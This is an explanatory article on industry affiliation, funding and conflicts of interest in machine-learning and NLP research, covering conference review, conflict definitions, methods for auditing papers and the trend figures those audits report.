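# Industry participation and conflicts of interest in machine-learning and NLP research

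## What counts as a conflict of interest in machine-learning research?

A conflict of interest is a relationship that tends to make a person's professional judgment less reliable, whether or not it does so in a particular case. In machine learning (ML), which builds programs that learn from data, and natural language processing (NLP), which deals with human language, the relationship is usually with a company. Technology companies employ many of the people who publish in these fields, fund university laboratories, and sell products that published results can help or hurt. People in medicine have argued about the same arrangement for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from there.

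### How a paper gets published

ML and NLP researchers publish mainly at annual conferences rather than in journals. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the large general ones, CVPR covers computer vision, and ACL and EMNLP are the leading ones in NLP. Researchers review one another's submissions, so the same person is often an author and a reviewer in the same season.

Under the review process in the NeurIPS handbook (2026), authors upload an anonymous paper of up to nine pages. Reviewers bid for submissions, then mark each assigned paper for quality, clarity, significance and originality and give it an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), with 3 and 4 as borderline. An area chair, a senior researcher who looks after a batch of papers, writes a first summary of what the authors would need to fix. The authors reply, the reviewers discuss, and the area chair writes a final "meta-review"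 with a decision, which a more senior chair checks for consistency with others. The scores alone do not decide the outcome. In NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), the organisers tell area chairs that their judgment in weighing the reviews "largely determines our program".

NLP conferences share one reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review. Authors submit a paper to a common pool, where reviewers and an area chair assess it. Authors then commit the finished reviews to a particular conference, whose program chairs decide whether to accept the paper. According to ACL Rolling Review's *Peer review process participants*, the area chair also recommends whether the conference could accept the paper as it stands.

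Both systems use double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities. The blinding is imperfect because authors may post a version with their names online during review, and NeurIPS can only ask reviewers not to look for it. Because of the blinding, NeurIPS authors also leave out their acknowledgements until the paper is accepted, so reviewers who follow the rules score the work without knowing who funded it.

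### The kinds of tie

Employment is the most obvious tie between a researcher and a company, because the researcher lists the company as an affiliation on the paper. Some people hold university and company posts at the same time, and the paper shows this dual affiliation only if they list both.

Other ties to companies don't appear in a paper's author line. For *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues searched the CVs and web pages of 681 people who had published at ACL 2022. They recorded current and past company jobs, internships, and grants or awards from companies. An internship is a few months of paid research at a company, usually during a doctorate. Companies also give students scholarships.

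Support can come in kind as well. Training or testing a large model takes expensive computing time, and companies donate some of it, along with access to their models. NeurIPS expects authors to declare, among other things, donated chips and cloud computing, sabbaticals at companies, lecture fees and seats on a start-up's advisory board. The checklist that accompanies *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) has an even longer list, which includes shares in a company with an interest in language models and relatives who work for one. Authors must report these whether or not they think the work was affected. The team had little to declare. One author worked for a bank that had no part in the research, and a Swiss public grant covered the model access, which cost about 70 dollars.

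Ties also matter among the people who review papers and run conferences. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) found that all but one of the NeurIPS workshops on ethics or fairness from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser with a current or recent post in Big Tech, which they defined as fourteen large technology companies. (The exception, on AI in finance, had the heads of AI from four banks.) They also found at least two of these companies among NeurIPS's top-tier sponsors in every year since 2015. Sponsorship does not necessarily give sponsors influence over the programme. ACL, the learned society behind the main NLP conferences, gives them no say over paper selection, committees, invited speakers or best-paper awards. Sponsors can get a list of attendees who agree to appear on it, and a separate list of those who want to talk about jobs.

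### A definition, and what it leaves open

*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) counts company ties in NLP using a definition from Michael Davis and Andrew Stark's book *Conflict of Interest in the Professions* (2001). Under this definition, a person has a conflict of interest if she is in a relationship that requires her to exercise judgment on someone else's behalf and has a special interest that tends to interfere with that judgment. "Interest" is deliberately broad, covering "any influence, loyalty, concern, emotion, or other feature of a situation" that tends to make her judgment less reliable than it would normally be.

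In research, an author is most naturally seen as exercising judgment on the reader's behalf. The author chooses the data sets, decides how much effort to spend tuning a rival's system, and picks which failed runs to mention, and the reader sees little of this. A reviewer similarly exercises judgment for the conference.

A researcher can have a conflict of interest even if it does not affect her judgment or her paper. Many people find this unfair and argue that research should be judged without regard to money. The fullest reply comes from medicine, in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 report. Outsiders can rarely establish a motive, and a serious attempt would be intrusive. The researcher may not know her own motives, since even small gifts seem to influence people without their noticing. Many people who rely on the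 research lack the skill to judge it, and those who have the skill may find an error only after the damage is done. The National Academies committee therefore treats a conflict as a fact about someone's situation, not as an accusation. It also objects to the common contrast between "actual" and merely "perceived" conflicts, arguing that once money has biased a judgment, the offence is a different one, such as scientific misconduct.

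Conflicts of interest also vary in severity. According to the National Academies, influence is more likely when the interest is more valuable, the relationship is longer and closer, and the person has more discretion. The possible harm depends on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone independent checks it. These criteria come from drug trials and patient care, but they apply to ML well enough to help with cases that the definition alone leaves unclear.

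### Three cases

An engineer who publishes an evaluation of her own employer's language model meets both conditions for a conflict of interest, because readers depend on her choice of tests, and she has a salary, perhaps shares, and colleagues who built the model. Her tie to the company is close and continuing. She also has wide discretion, and few outsiders can repeat her work if the company keeps the model's workings private. This is as strong a conflict as a research paper is likely to involve. It is also the easiest to see, since the company's name appears at the top of the paper, and readers can allow for it.

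Suppose a professor has a company grant for work on speech recognition and publishes a proof about a statistical method in which the company has no stake. She still owes her readers sound judgment, but it is hard to say how the grant would interfere with it, so the second condition fails. Work that is truly unrelated to a funder's interests can be hard to identify, however, because the largest technology companies have an interest in a great deal of ML. A professor who hopes for a renewal may also care what her funder thinks of papers that the grant did not pay for. If her next paper compares her funder's models with other companies' models, she does have a conflict. The National Academies is less concerned about a single grant that the university administers than about years of funding or a consulting fee paid to her personally.

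The former intern is the hardest case to classify. Suppose a doctoral student spent a summer at a company two years ago and now writes about that company's system. Her findings cannot change what she was paid, but she still has loyalty to her former colleagues, which the Davis and Stark wording covers, and possibly the hope of a job, which is a much stronger interest. If she does hope for a job, she has a conflict, though usually a milder one than the engineer's. A conflict is hard to find if she writes about something unrelated or lost touch with the company long ago. How long a tie should count is a matter of convention, and NeurIPS sets the limit for declarations at 36 months.

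Company ties are common among academic NLP researchers. Among the ACL 2022 authors whose records Abdalla and colleagues could find online, 66% of faculty had received company funding and 74% of students had held a company scholarship or internship. If every such tie counted as a conflict of interest in every paper, the term would apply to most of the field and give readers very little information.

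Nobody can weigh tens of thousands of papers individually in this way, so audits apply the same rule to every paper in a large collection, using its listed affiliations and funding. A paper is industry-affiliated if at least one author lists a for-profit company, and industry-funded if its acknowledgements or funding record name a company as a funder. Bosten and Kleinberg hold that a company affiliation creates a conflict "by definition", so they count every industry-affiliated paper as containing one. They call this a literal and strict reading and accept that others are plausible. Their rule counts the engineer's paper, and would do so even if it were a proof with no bearing on any product. It misses the professor's and the student's papers, which would be labelled purely academic. Because such counts measure visible ties, they may include papers without a conflict and miss papers with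 one.

### The reviewing sense

Conference organisers use "conflict of interest" in a narrower sense. Under ACL's rules, a person has a conflict with a submission if she is one of its authors, works at the same company or institution as one, or has been an author's student, supervisor or collaborator in the previous five years. Anyone with a conflict must stay out of the decision. NeurIPS has similar rules with a three-year limit, and adds family and close friends.

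Money need not come into it. Two colleagues at a public university who have never dealt with a company may not review each other. The remedy is different as well. A reviewer with a conflict steps aside and someone else takes the paper, whereas an author cannot step aside from her own work, so the usual remedy for her is disclosure, a statement of the funding and relationships that could have influenced it. (At ACL venues authors make such disclosures confidentially, and readers do not see them.)

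The specific tests at ACL and NeurIPS miss some conflicts that the Davis and Stark definition covers. For example, a professor whose laboratory runs on one company's grants would have a conflict under that definition if she reviewed a paper by the company's employees, even if she had met none of them. The specific tests would not identify her, because she shares no employer with the authors and has never written with them. ACL's list ends with a catch-all for any other circumstance that could cause bias, and NeurIPS lets people declare further conflicts themselves, but both depend on her recognising the conflict. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025), which deals largely with the neighbouring field of social media research, reports that several academics with substantial company funding served as editors or reviewers of work relevant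 to their funders.

### Why the ties exist, and what people make of them

Researchers who work with companies gain data sets and equipment they could not otherwise afford, and a better chance that someone will use their work. Companies gain access to public funding, public trust and future employees, according to Bosten and Kleinberg's summary of earlier studies. Berman, Williams and Cohen (2025) interviewed 90 academics in university AI networks for *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research* and found that national funders and university leaders encourage company investment. The academics used companies' interest to pursue their own goals, but sometimes gave up those goals to suit the company.

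Supporters of industry participation point to the money it brings and what that money produces. Abdalla and colleagues cite studies from other fields that link industry funding to more patents and publications. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, takes corporate sponsorship because it lowers the cost of attending, but also concedes in its policy that such money raises doubts about independence, as Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023) discuss in *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*. Even Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who are severe critics, do not want an "absolute firewall", since companies hold data that academics cannot get elsewhere.

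The critics draw on history, especially in medicine, where company-sponsored studies tend to favour the sponsor. Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies with tobacco companies, which funded academics to improve their image, influence universities, steer research questions and find sympathetic experts. They do not claim that technology companies have the same intentions. Litigation revealed the tobacco industry's motives, and no comparable record exists for technology. The comparison can help identify what to look for in ML, but it is not evidence that the same thing has happened there.

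Bak-Coleman and colleagues worry about a subtler problem, which they call industrial selection. A company doesn't have to influence anyone if it can choose, from a varied group of honest scientists, to fund those whose methods and questions already suit it. Those scientists publish more, win promotion, and eventually edit journals and review papers. No one has to compromise their judgment, so an inquiry into each researcher's conflicts could clear everyone while the field still drifted toward the work companies prefer to fund.

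## How do audits find industry ties in tens of thousands of papers?

An audit applies the same rule to every paper, so the rule has to work on text that software can find, usually the author line at the top of the paper or the acknowledgements at the end. Both come in PDF files, which record where each letter sits on the page but have no field for an author's employer, so the software may extract the wrong text. The rule may then misjudge what kind of organisation the text names.

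### Matching names at the top of the paper

The simplest approach is a keyword search. In *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, Hagendorff and Meding (2020) downloaded the 10,807 papers they could get from NeurIPS, CVPR and ICML for 2015 to 2019, of which 10,772 had searchable text. They looked for 16 academic terms, such as "University" and "INRIA", and 34 industry terms, nearly all company names. For most papers they searched only the text before the word "abstract", where names and affiliations normally appear. They counted a paper with terms from both lists as mixed, one with only academic terms as purely academic, and one with only industry terms as industry-only. To avoid cherry-picking, they took terms only from existing tallies of who publishes at the big conferences. About 90% of the papers matched at least one term,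 and the rest got no label.

Some of the 34 industry terms do not name companies. The Vector Institute in Toronto is a non-profit, and Data61 belongs to Australia's national science agency. Many Vector Institute researchers also work at the University of Toronto, and any paper on which they list both would count as a collaboration between a university and a company. The institute opened in 2017, in the middle of the period, so this error adds to any rise in such papers. The term "Toyota" also matches the Toyota Technological Institute, a university. Its name contains none of the academic terms, so a paper written entirely there would count as industry-only.

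The search ignores capitals and finds terms inside longer words, so an author called Huber would trigger "Uber". The exceptions are "MIT", "NEC" and "Intel", which need a space on either side, since "Intel" would otherwise match "intelligence". In 2017, ICML moved affiliations to the bottom left of the first page, so for papers from that year on, Hagendorff and Meding kept up to the first 5,000 characters. That can include much of the introduction, so a university paper that mentions Google in its opening paragraphs could count as mixed. They think this happens rarely, but they report no hand check, and they ask readers to treat their results as general trends rather than exact numbers.

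Before the matching step, Bosten and Kleinberg ran their PDFs through GROBID, open-source software that divides a paper into labelled parts. This puts each affiliation in its own field, so a company named in the introduction should not be mistaken for an author's employer. They began with 66,924 papers from the main ACL venues since 2000. They dropped 1,612 because the conversion failed or data were missing, 3,687 because an author had no affiliation or the software had garbled it, and 2,275 because the file was a whole volume of proceedings. Finally, they removed 663 files with more than 100 references or authors, which left 58,687 papers. This last filter was meant to remove badly formatted files, but it would also remove a genuine survey with a long bibliography.

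The auditors then sorted the affiliations with text patterns, which they refined by repeatedly checking the results. An affiliation counts as industry if it contains a corporate abbreviation such as "Ltd" or "GmbH", or a brand name such as Meta, OpenAI or Uber. Universities, research institutes and non-profit companies count as non-industry, as do a few doubtful cases. The abbreviations catch companies that a list of names would miss, since "GmbH" identifies a German company even if the auditors have never heard of it. The patterns can still miss a start-up that gives only its trading name.

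The patterns assigned a category to 99.62% of affiliations. This figure measures coverage, so it includes any affiliations that were labeled incorrectly. Bosten and Kleinberg do not report an error rate from a hand-checked sample.

Abdalla and colleagues audited the largest collection, 78,187 papers in the ACL Anthology from 1965 to 2022. They took the affiliations from S2ORC, a public collection of machine-readable research papers, and searched them for the 100 largest technology companies on a New York Stock Exchange list. Using an existing list let others repeat the study and kept the team from favouring particular companies. The team acknowledges that the list can leave out private companies, including OpenAI and Hugging Face. They found authors from 45 of the 100 companies.

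The list also dates from October 2022, although the papers go back to 1965. A company that did a lot of language research in the 1980s counts only if it was among the largest in 2022, or if its name is listed as an alias of one that was. This makes the early share of industry papers look smaller than it was.

Their matching is "fuzzy", so it accepts a name with a letter or two wrong. This helps with old papers, where software misreads scanned pages, but it is risky with short names. The team describes the limit as fewer than two errors, but the sample pattern in their appendix allows two, which is enough to turn "data" into "Meta". They do not explain how they screened out such matches. Their results for universities suggest that partial matches did get through. "University of Technology" and "National University" appear as institutions, and York University in Toronto has a higher citation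 score than New York University, whose name contains "York University".

The team extracted 23,606 author affiliations, fewer than one for every three papers. The low number makes sense if it includes only distinct affiliations. If it includes every affiliation, most papers yielded none, and those papers would be included in the total but never counted as industry.

### Reading the acknowledgements

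None of these labels depends on who paid for the work. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used funding records from Scopus, a large commercial database of publications, which draws them mainly from acknowledgements. They covered 49,811 papers from ten conferences between 1998 and 2022, two each for general AI, computer vision, machine learning, NLP and web search. NeurIPS is missing because they could not match it in Scopus, and ICML takes its place. (Their counts for the ten conferences add up to 51,233, a difference they do not explain.)

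Most of the work was deciding which funders were companies. To catch companies that rarely publish at conferences, one audit followed citations two steps out from the conference papers, in both directions, and collected 78,333 funder names. One person reviewed the 4,206 names that appeared at least ten times and marked 382 as companies, which came to 216 after merging variants such as "Google" and "Google Cloud". Software then added another 2,754 names that were at least 90% similar to one of those 216. The manually reviewed names were 5% of the total but accounted for 74% of funding mentions.

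Gnewuch and Ruas call their funding data a lower bound because authors sometimes forget to name a funder or choose not to. Scopus also makes errors in recording funders. Gnewuch and Ruas's matching can miss a small company that funded only a few papers and whose name resembles none of the 216. It can also wrongly count a charity or public body whose name is similar to a company's. The true share of industry-funded papers is probably higher than their figure, but the figure is not a strict minimum.

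Their label for papers without a recorded funder, "non-funded", can mislead because company employees do not usually acknowledge their salaries as funding. A paper written entirely by Google staff could therefore be grouped with one by a student who has no grant.

Hagendorff and Meding also used acknowledgements, though only for the 6,632 papers they had labelled purely academic. They found a readable acknowledgement section in 5,221 of these and searched it for their industry terms. The search counts any mention of a company, whether the paper acknowledges a grant from Google, thanks a friend who works there, or thanks the people who labelled its data on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where the academics are paying customers. Such a match is weaker evidence of a tie than a funder listed in Scopus.

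### Asking a language model

Unlike a list, a language model can classify an unfamiliar name from its context. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, mainly studied whether authors share their code and data, but they also labelled affiliations to compare industry with academia. They collected 56,800 papers from the main programmes of AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS between 2014 and 2024. They sent the full text of each to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a low-cost Google model, with 20 questions. One question asked whether the authors came from academia, industry or both, and the model had to quote the supporting text. The team estimated that the input for all the papers would cost about 222 dollars.

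The model was instructed to use e-mail addresses as well as the names of institutions. An ending such as .edu suggests a university, and .com or .ai suggests a company. This helps with start-ups that aren't on any list, but the model could misclassify a professor who gives a personal Gmail address.

The team refined the wording of the questions on 400 hand-labelled papers. Only 11 were industry-only, too few to test whether the model could identify such papers, so the audit merges mixed and industry-only papers into one industry-affiliated group. In five runs on the 400 papers, the model gave the same answer about affiliation more than 95% of the time.

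They then drew 160 papers at random from the whole collection and labelled them by hand. The model had marked 71 of these as industry-affiliated, and 66 of them were. It missed two industry papers and correctly marked the other 87 as purely academic. (These counts are inferred from the percentages the team reports.) So the model caught 97% of the industry papers and correctly cleared 95% of the academic ones. Of the five audits, only this one reports a test that gives both rates. But the sample is small. With five errors among 92 academic papers, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 12%. The sample also pools papers from the whole period, so it can't be used to tell whether the model does worse on older papers.

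Researchers who use a model to classify affiliations still have to define industry. Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Us?*, studied the limitations that authors acknowledge in 16,067 ACL and EMNLP papers from 2020 to 2025, and used a model to separate large companies from all other affiliations. They defined large companies as those in the Forbes Global 2000, a ranking of the world's biggest public companies, and put everyone else, including universities and small start-ups, in a single "non-large company" group. In manual checks, the extracted affiliations matched a person's reading for 96% of 50 papers, and the labels matched for 90% of 80 affiliations. They labelled each distinct affiliation once and applied that label to every paper containing it, so one mistake about a common affiliation would affect many papers.

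### Checking people by hand

Abdalla and colleagues also ran a CV study alongside their automatic search, examining a much smaller sample in much more detail. They picked one author at random from each long and short paper at ACL 2022, never the same person twice, which gave 701 people. Five members of the team looked up the selected authors' CVs and web pages. European data-protection law required the team to notify these people, so it e-mailed them all. Nine withdrew, and the team dropped 11 others it could not reach, leaving 681.

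People who read CVs also make mistakes, so someone outside the original group relabelled 20 of the authors. The table gives the share of cases in which the two labels agreed. For ties that can involve several companies, the looser measure requires only that both annotators found a tie, and the stricter one requires that they listed exactly the same companies.

| What the annotators looked for | Agreed on whether there was a tie | Agreed on the exact answer |
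|---|---|---|
| Current company affiliation | not reported | 85% |
| Grants or awards from companies | 85% | 54% |
| Past company employment | 75% | 65% |
| Company internships | 71% | 43% |

These agreement rates are respectable for grants and rather weak for internships, given that two people guessing yes or no at random would agree half the time. The check is also too small to be precise. If two people agree on 17 cases out of 20, the rate over all the CVs could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 95%. The team therefore based most of its results only on whether a tie existed, not on which companies it involved.

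Most disagreements arose because one annotator found information that the other missed. Annotators were told to put "unknown" if, for example, a professor of 20 years' standing listed no grants, because she had probably won at least one. They could put "no" only if the CV was complete enough to make the absence believable. This avoids treating missing information as evidence of independence, but it leaves many unknowns, and people with more company ties may be more or less likely than others to put a CV online.

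The CV study and the automatic labels both cover ACL 2022, so Abdalla and colleagues could have used the study to check the labels. They used it instead to add information that papers do not contain, such as past jobs, and to compare broad patterns. They did not report how often the automatic search labeled individual papers correctly.

### One paper under every rule

Suppose a doctoral student writes a paper with her professor and a friend who works at a start-up. The student and the professor list their university. The friend lists the start-up's trading name, without "Ltd" or a similar suffix, and an e-mail address ending in .ai. In the acknowledgements, the professor thanks Google for a grant. The paper is mixed, because one author works for a company, and also industry-funded, because of the grant.

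No real paper could appear in all the collections, because the ACL Anthology does not include NeurIPS, CVPR or ICML papers. But we can still work out how each rule would classify this hypothetical one.

| Audit | Likely label | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hagendorff and Meding | Purely academic, with an industry acknowledgement | "University" and "Google" are on the lists, but the start-up is not |
| Bosten and Kleinberg | Academic | The start-up's name contains no corporate abbreviation or known brand |
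| Abdalla and colleagues | No industry affiliation | The start-up is not among the 100 largest listed companies |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | Industry-funded | Google is a known funder, provided that Scopus recorded the grant |
| Coakley and colleagues | Industry-affiliated | The model can use the start-up's name and the .ai address |
| Thaeprasit and colleagues | Non-large company | The start-up and the university fall in the same group |

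Small changes to the paper would change the labels. If the friend had written "GmbH" after the company's name, Bosten and Kleinberg's patterns would have caught it. If he had worked at Microsoft, every rule that uses affiliations would have found the tie. If the professor had forgotten to thank Google, Gnewuch and Ruas would have no evidence of company funding and might count the paper as non-funded, although its funding would be the same.

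The CV study's record would depend on which of the three authors the team happened to draw. It would show a current company job for the friend and a company grant for the professor. For the student, it might show nothing, or it might show a company internship that none of the other methods could detect because the paper doesn't mention it.

Some of these differences are mistakes and others are choices. Abdalla and colleagues set out to measure Big Tech, so leaving out a small start-up is intentional. A reader would be wrong, however, to take their figure as the share of papers with an author from any company.

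### What labelling errors do to a trend

Even a fairly accurate rule can give a misleading count. Two numbers describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of true industry papers that the rule labels as industry. Specificity is the share of other papers that it correctly leaves alone. If the true share of industry papers is *p*, then:

observed share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

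The first part of the sum is the industry papers that the rule catches, and the second is the academic papers that it mislabels as industry.

If 15% of papers have an industry author, a rule with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity correctly flags 13.5% of all papers and wrongly flags another 4.25%, so the audit reports 17.75%, which is slightly too high. If the true share is only 2%, the same rule correctly flags 1.8% and wrongly flags 4.9%, so the audit reports 6.7%, more than three times the true share. When industry papers are rare, there are many academic papers to mislabel and few industry papers to miss. In a field where industry was once scarce and then grew, the earliest years are therefore the most distorted.

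These errors also distort the apparent growth. If the true share rose from 2% to 15%, more than sevenfold, the audit would show a rise from 6.7% to 17.75%, less than threefold. The rise in percentage points shrinks less, from 13 to about 11, so an audit with these error rates is a better guide to how many points the share gained than to how many times it multiplied. The two kinds of error cancel out when the true share is one third, and above that the audit underestimates the share.

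Mislabelled papers also weaken any comparison between industry and academic work. If the true share were 2%, nearly three quarters of the papers this rule labels as industry would be academic. If industry papers attracted more citations in those years, the academic papers in the industry group would lower its average and hide most of the difference.

If auditors know both error rates, they can run the formula backwards to recover the true share:

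*p* = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this turns 17.75% back into 15%, but the correction depends on how accurate the error rates are. In the hand-checked sample from Coakley and colleagues, 42.5% of papers had an industry author and the model's estimate was 44.4%, so there is little to correct. But if the same model's estimate were 10% for a conference in a given year, the true share could be about 8% or even zero, because its false alarm rate is uncertain.

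The formula also assumes that error rates stay the same from year to year, which is doubtful for several of these audits. Scanning errors are more common in old papers, and a company list drawn up in 2022 fits recent papers better. Suppose the true share is 15% throughout and specificity is 99%, but sensitivity rises from 50% in the early years to 90% in the late ones. The audit would then report a rise from about 8% to about 14%, although the true share had not changed. Constant errors, by contrast, make growth look smaller than it was. To measure either effect, an auditor would need hand-checked papers from both the early and the late years.

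## How much research involves industry, and how has that changed?

At the leading conferences, roughly a third to a half of recent papers have at least one author who works for a company. Few have only company authors. The share with at least one company author rose steeply in the second half of the 2010s, mostly because companies and universities wrote more papers together. Since about 2020, it seems to have fallen slightly at the general AI and ML conferences, while in NLP it has stayed roughly the same.

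Another audit, *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (Kotseruba, Papagelis and Tsotsos, 2021), labelled 14,686 papers from five conferences between 2010 and 2019. The software's output had to be corrected by hand for more than half of them. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) covered AAAI and IJCAI, two long-running general AI conferences, from 2010 to 2023. The newest figures come from preprints, which are papers posted online before or instead of peer review. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) used a language model to label papers from 2021 to 2025 in the AI section of arXiv, the main preprint site for computer science. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) studied Brazil's national AI conference.

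| Audit | Venue | What the audit counts | Years and share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdalla and colleagues | ACL Anthology | An author at one of the 100 largest listed technology companies | 1.5% in 1995, 5% in 2017, 14% in 2022 |
| Bosten and Kleinberg | Main ACL venues and workshops | An author at any for-profit company | 27.65% over 2000–2024, peak of 36% in 2022 |
| Bosten and Kleinberg | Main ACL venues and workshops | Only authors at for-profit companies | 2.68% over 2000–2024 |
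| Kotseruba and colleagues | Five computer vision conferences | An author at a company or company-run institute | Under 20% in 2010, over 40% in 2019 |
| Coakley and colleagues | AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI, NeurIPS | An author at any company | About 43% over 2014–2024 |
| Yamauchi and Katsurai | AAAI, IJCAI | Authors from both a company and academia | 9% over 2010–2023 |
| Maganur and Kejriwal | arXiv preprints in AI | An author at any company | About 36% in 2021, about 36% in 2025 |
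| Almeida and colleagues | BRACIS | An author at any company | 3.6% in 2015, 7.6% in 2025 |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | Ten AI conferences | A company named as funder | 0.6% in 1998, 4% in 2016, 11% in 2020, 9% in 2022 |

The 43% figure from Coakley and colleagues is based on a sample of 160 papers they checked by hand, so it could be off by about eight points either way. The shares for Yamauchi and Katsurai and for Maganur and Kejriwal are calculated from the counts they report.

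Yamauchi and Katsurai's estimate that 9% of papers have both company and academic authors is probably too low. Coakley and colleagues refined their questions on 400 hand-labelled papers from AAAI and IJCAI in 2013 to 2016, and 58 of those (14.5%) had both. The 9% estimate is lower even though it includes later years, when such papers became more common. If Yamauchi and Katsurai missed a similar fraction of these papers every year, their trend is still informative.

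### Two figures for NLP in 2022

Abdalla and colleagues put industry's share of NLP papers in 2022 at 14%, and Bosten and Kleinberg put it at 36%. Most of the gap is probably because the teams set out to count different things. Only Bosten and Kleinberg's audit can include private firms such as OpenAI and companies outside the 100 largest.

Bosten and Kleinberg also covered only some of the more than 34 venues in the ACL Anthology. Those include the three with the highest Big Tech shares (EMNLP, ACL and NAACL), so the other venues lower the Anthology's average. The gap may also be wider because Bosten and Kleinberg dropped papers with no readable affiliation, whereas Abdalla and colleagues appear to have kept them in the total.

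The CV study gives a rough check on which figure is nearer to the share of papers with any company author. It examined one author from each ACL 2022 paper and found that 30% of them worked for a company. Some of the remaining papers will have company authors who were not examined, so at least about 30% of the papers at that conference probably had a company author. The check is loose because a CV shows an author's present job, which may be newer than the paper. Still, it supports a figure in the thirties for industry as a whole. The automatic search found a Big Tech author on only 20% of ACL papers in 2019 to 2021.

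The two audits also give different histories. In the Big Tech count, industry was almost absent from NLP in the 1990s and then nearly tripled its share in the five years to 2022. In Bosten and Kleinberg's count, the share fell at the start of the 2000s, stayed below 25% from 2002 to 2018, and has been above 25% since. Bosten and Kleinberg's history is more believable for the early years, because the Big Tech list dates from 2022. Both counts show a sharp rise from about 2017 or 2018. By 2024, more than a third of papers in Bosten and Kleinberg's collection still had a company author, so there had been no large fall since the 2022 peak.

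### The rise in machine learning and computer vision

From 2015 to 2019, the purely academic share of papers at NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR fell by 2.9 percentage points a year (95% CI 2.1 to 3.7), according to Hagendorff and Meding. The mixed share rose by 3.6 points a year (95% CI 2.7 to 4.4). The industry-only share barely changed, at 0.1 points a year, with a confidence interval that included zero. Over the whole period, purely academic papers therefore lost about 12 points and mixed papers gained about 14.

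If every paper had a label, the three slopes would sum to zero. They sum to 0.8 percentage points a year, so the share of papers that matched none of the search terms must have shrunk by about that much. Better matching could therefore explain up to about a fifth of the growth in mixed papers.

Computer vision changed in much the same way over a longer period. Kotseruba and colleagues found that the mixed share of papers more than doubled between 2010 and 2019, from 15% to 37%, while the industry-only share fluctuated between 2% and 6%. Over the same period, the share of authors who listed only a company rose from 7% to 17%, and the share who listed both a company and an academic institution rose from under 1% to 9%. The change was greatest among prominent researchers. Of the 100 authors most central to the co-authorship network, about 20% had a company affiliation in 2010 and nearly 60%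 did in 2019.

In an earlier study, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) collected 171,000 papers from many computer science conferences. According to Abdalla and colleagues, they found that industry took part in more papers over time, but that the collaborations were mainly between large companies and universities ranked in the world's top 50. Average industry participation can therefore rise even if many universities have little contact with companies.

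Part of the rise is a result of larger teams, because a paper with more authors is more likely to include one from a company. If 15% of all authors worked for companies and authors were assigned to papers at random, 39% of three-author papers would include a company author, compared with 56% of five-author papers. In computer vision, purely academic papers had three authors on average in 2010 and 4.5 in 2019.

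Maganur and Kejriwal tried to remove this effect from their preprint data. For each month, they calculated the share of mixed papers that would be expected if authors teamed up at random, given the actual team sizes and the overall proportions of academic and company authors. They then divided the observed share by the expected one. The ratio was well below 1 in all the major subfields they examined, meaning that academics and company researchers worked together less than chance predicts.

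This does not show that collaboration between the sectors is unusually weak. Researchers mostly write with colleagues at their own institution, so almost any two kinds of institution would score below 1. The calculation also assumes that half of each mixed paper's authors work for companies, which is a guess. And because the data start in 2021, they cannot show whether the two sectors became more willing to work together during the rise. In computer vision, at least, larger teams cannot fully explain the rise, since the share of authors with company jobs also grew.

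Funding is harder to track. In Gnewuch and Ruas's data, the share of papers with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020. Hagendorff and Meding found company names in the acknowledgements of 15% to 20% of purely academic papers, with no significant trend between 2015 and 2019. A higher share is expected because their search counted any mention of a company. The trends may differ because funding grew mostly in papers that also had company authors, or because Scopus recorded funders more completely in later years, but neither study has the data to distinguish these explanations. Even at its height, company funding was much less common than public and non-profit funding, which supported about 51% of papers between 2018 and 2022.

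Single-year counts are an unreliable guide to these trends. Kotseruba and colleagues cite informal counts in which 20–25% of ICML papers had industry authors in 2017 and 45% did in 2018, and another in which 22.2% of ICML and NeurIPS papers did in 2019. The true share is very unlikely to have doubled and then halved in two years. Different people made these counts using different rules, and the choice of rules affects the result as much as a decade of real change.

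### Where industry concentrates

Industry-affiliated papers are most common at the most competitive NLP conferences. In Bosten and Kleinberg's data, 35% of papers at EMNLP and 32% at ACL had an author from a company, compared with 18% at workshops, which are smaller meetings on narrower topics. The share was 21% at SemEval, where teams compete on shared language tasks. Of the two journals, the newer *Transactions of the ACL* had 32% and *Computational Linguistics*, which publishes more traditional linguistic work, had 23%.

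These figures pool the years 2000 to 2024, so they partly reflect when each venue published its papers. A venue that published mostly in recent years will have a high industry share even if companies were no more drawn to it than to other venues at the time. EMNLP's yearly data begin only in 2007. But timing can't explain everything, because the yearly shares at EMNLP and the workshops began to diverge in 2016. In the Big Tech count, the share rose similarly at the main conferences between 2013–2015 and 2019–2021, from 5% to 20% at ACL and from 3% to about 25% at EMNLP.

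Bosten and Kleinberg also report more industry papers at the North American conference, NAACL, than at its European and Asia-Pacific counterparts. Their percentages support this only for the European conference, which has 24%, compared with 30% at both NAACL and the Asia-Pacific conference. The test statistic is larger for NAACL than for the Asia-Pacific conference because NAACL has published many more papers.

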